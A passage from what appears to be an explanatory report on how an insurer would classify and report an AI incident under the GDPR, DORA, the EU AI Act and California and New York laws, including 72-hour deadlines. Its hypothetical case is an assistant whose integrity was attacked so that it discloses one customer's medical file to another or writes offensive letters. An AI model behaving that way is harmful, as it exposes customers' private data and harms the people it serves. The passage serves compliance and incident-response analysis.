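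CoSAI also says that attacks on a model's integrity "are breaches", but this definition is broader than that of most breach laws, which concern personal data. If the altered assistant showed one customer another customer's medical file, the insurer would probably have to report it under the GDPR. If it only wrote offensive letters, the GDPR might not apply, although DORA still could if the disruption was serious enough. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) distinguishes between attacks on AI, misuse of AI and AI failures. How an incident is classified can affect contractual as well as legal duties.

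According to Meghnagi and colleagues, the EU's AI Act makes the providers of high-risk AI systems mainly responsible for reporting serious incidents. Article 26 also requires companies that use these systems to inform the provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident. An insurer that builds its own high-risk system may count as the provider, even if another company developed the model. An assistant that drafts letters about car claims is probably not high-risk, but a system that sets prices for life or health insurance would be. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so the insurer's lawyers would need to check which ones applied at the time.

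The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, also counts California and New York among the jurisdictions with AI incident reporting. Both states' laws target large developers, so the insurer, as a user, would have no duty to report under them. California requires reports within 15 days. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require reports within 72 hours from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

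The GDPR also gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach. If the insurer confirms at noon on Tuesday that its assistant disclosed a customer's file, the deadline is noon on Friday. One person could reread the 400 answers from server 3 by then, but not all 1,200.
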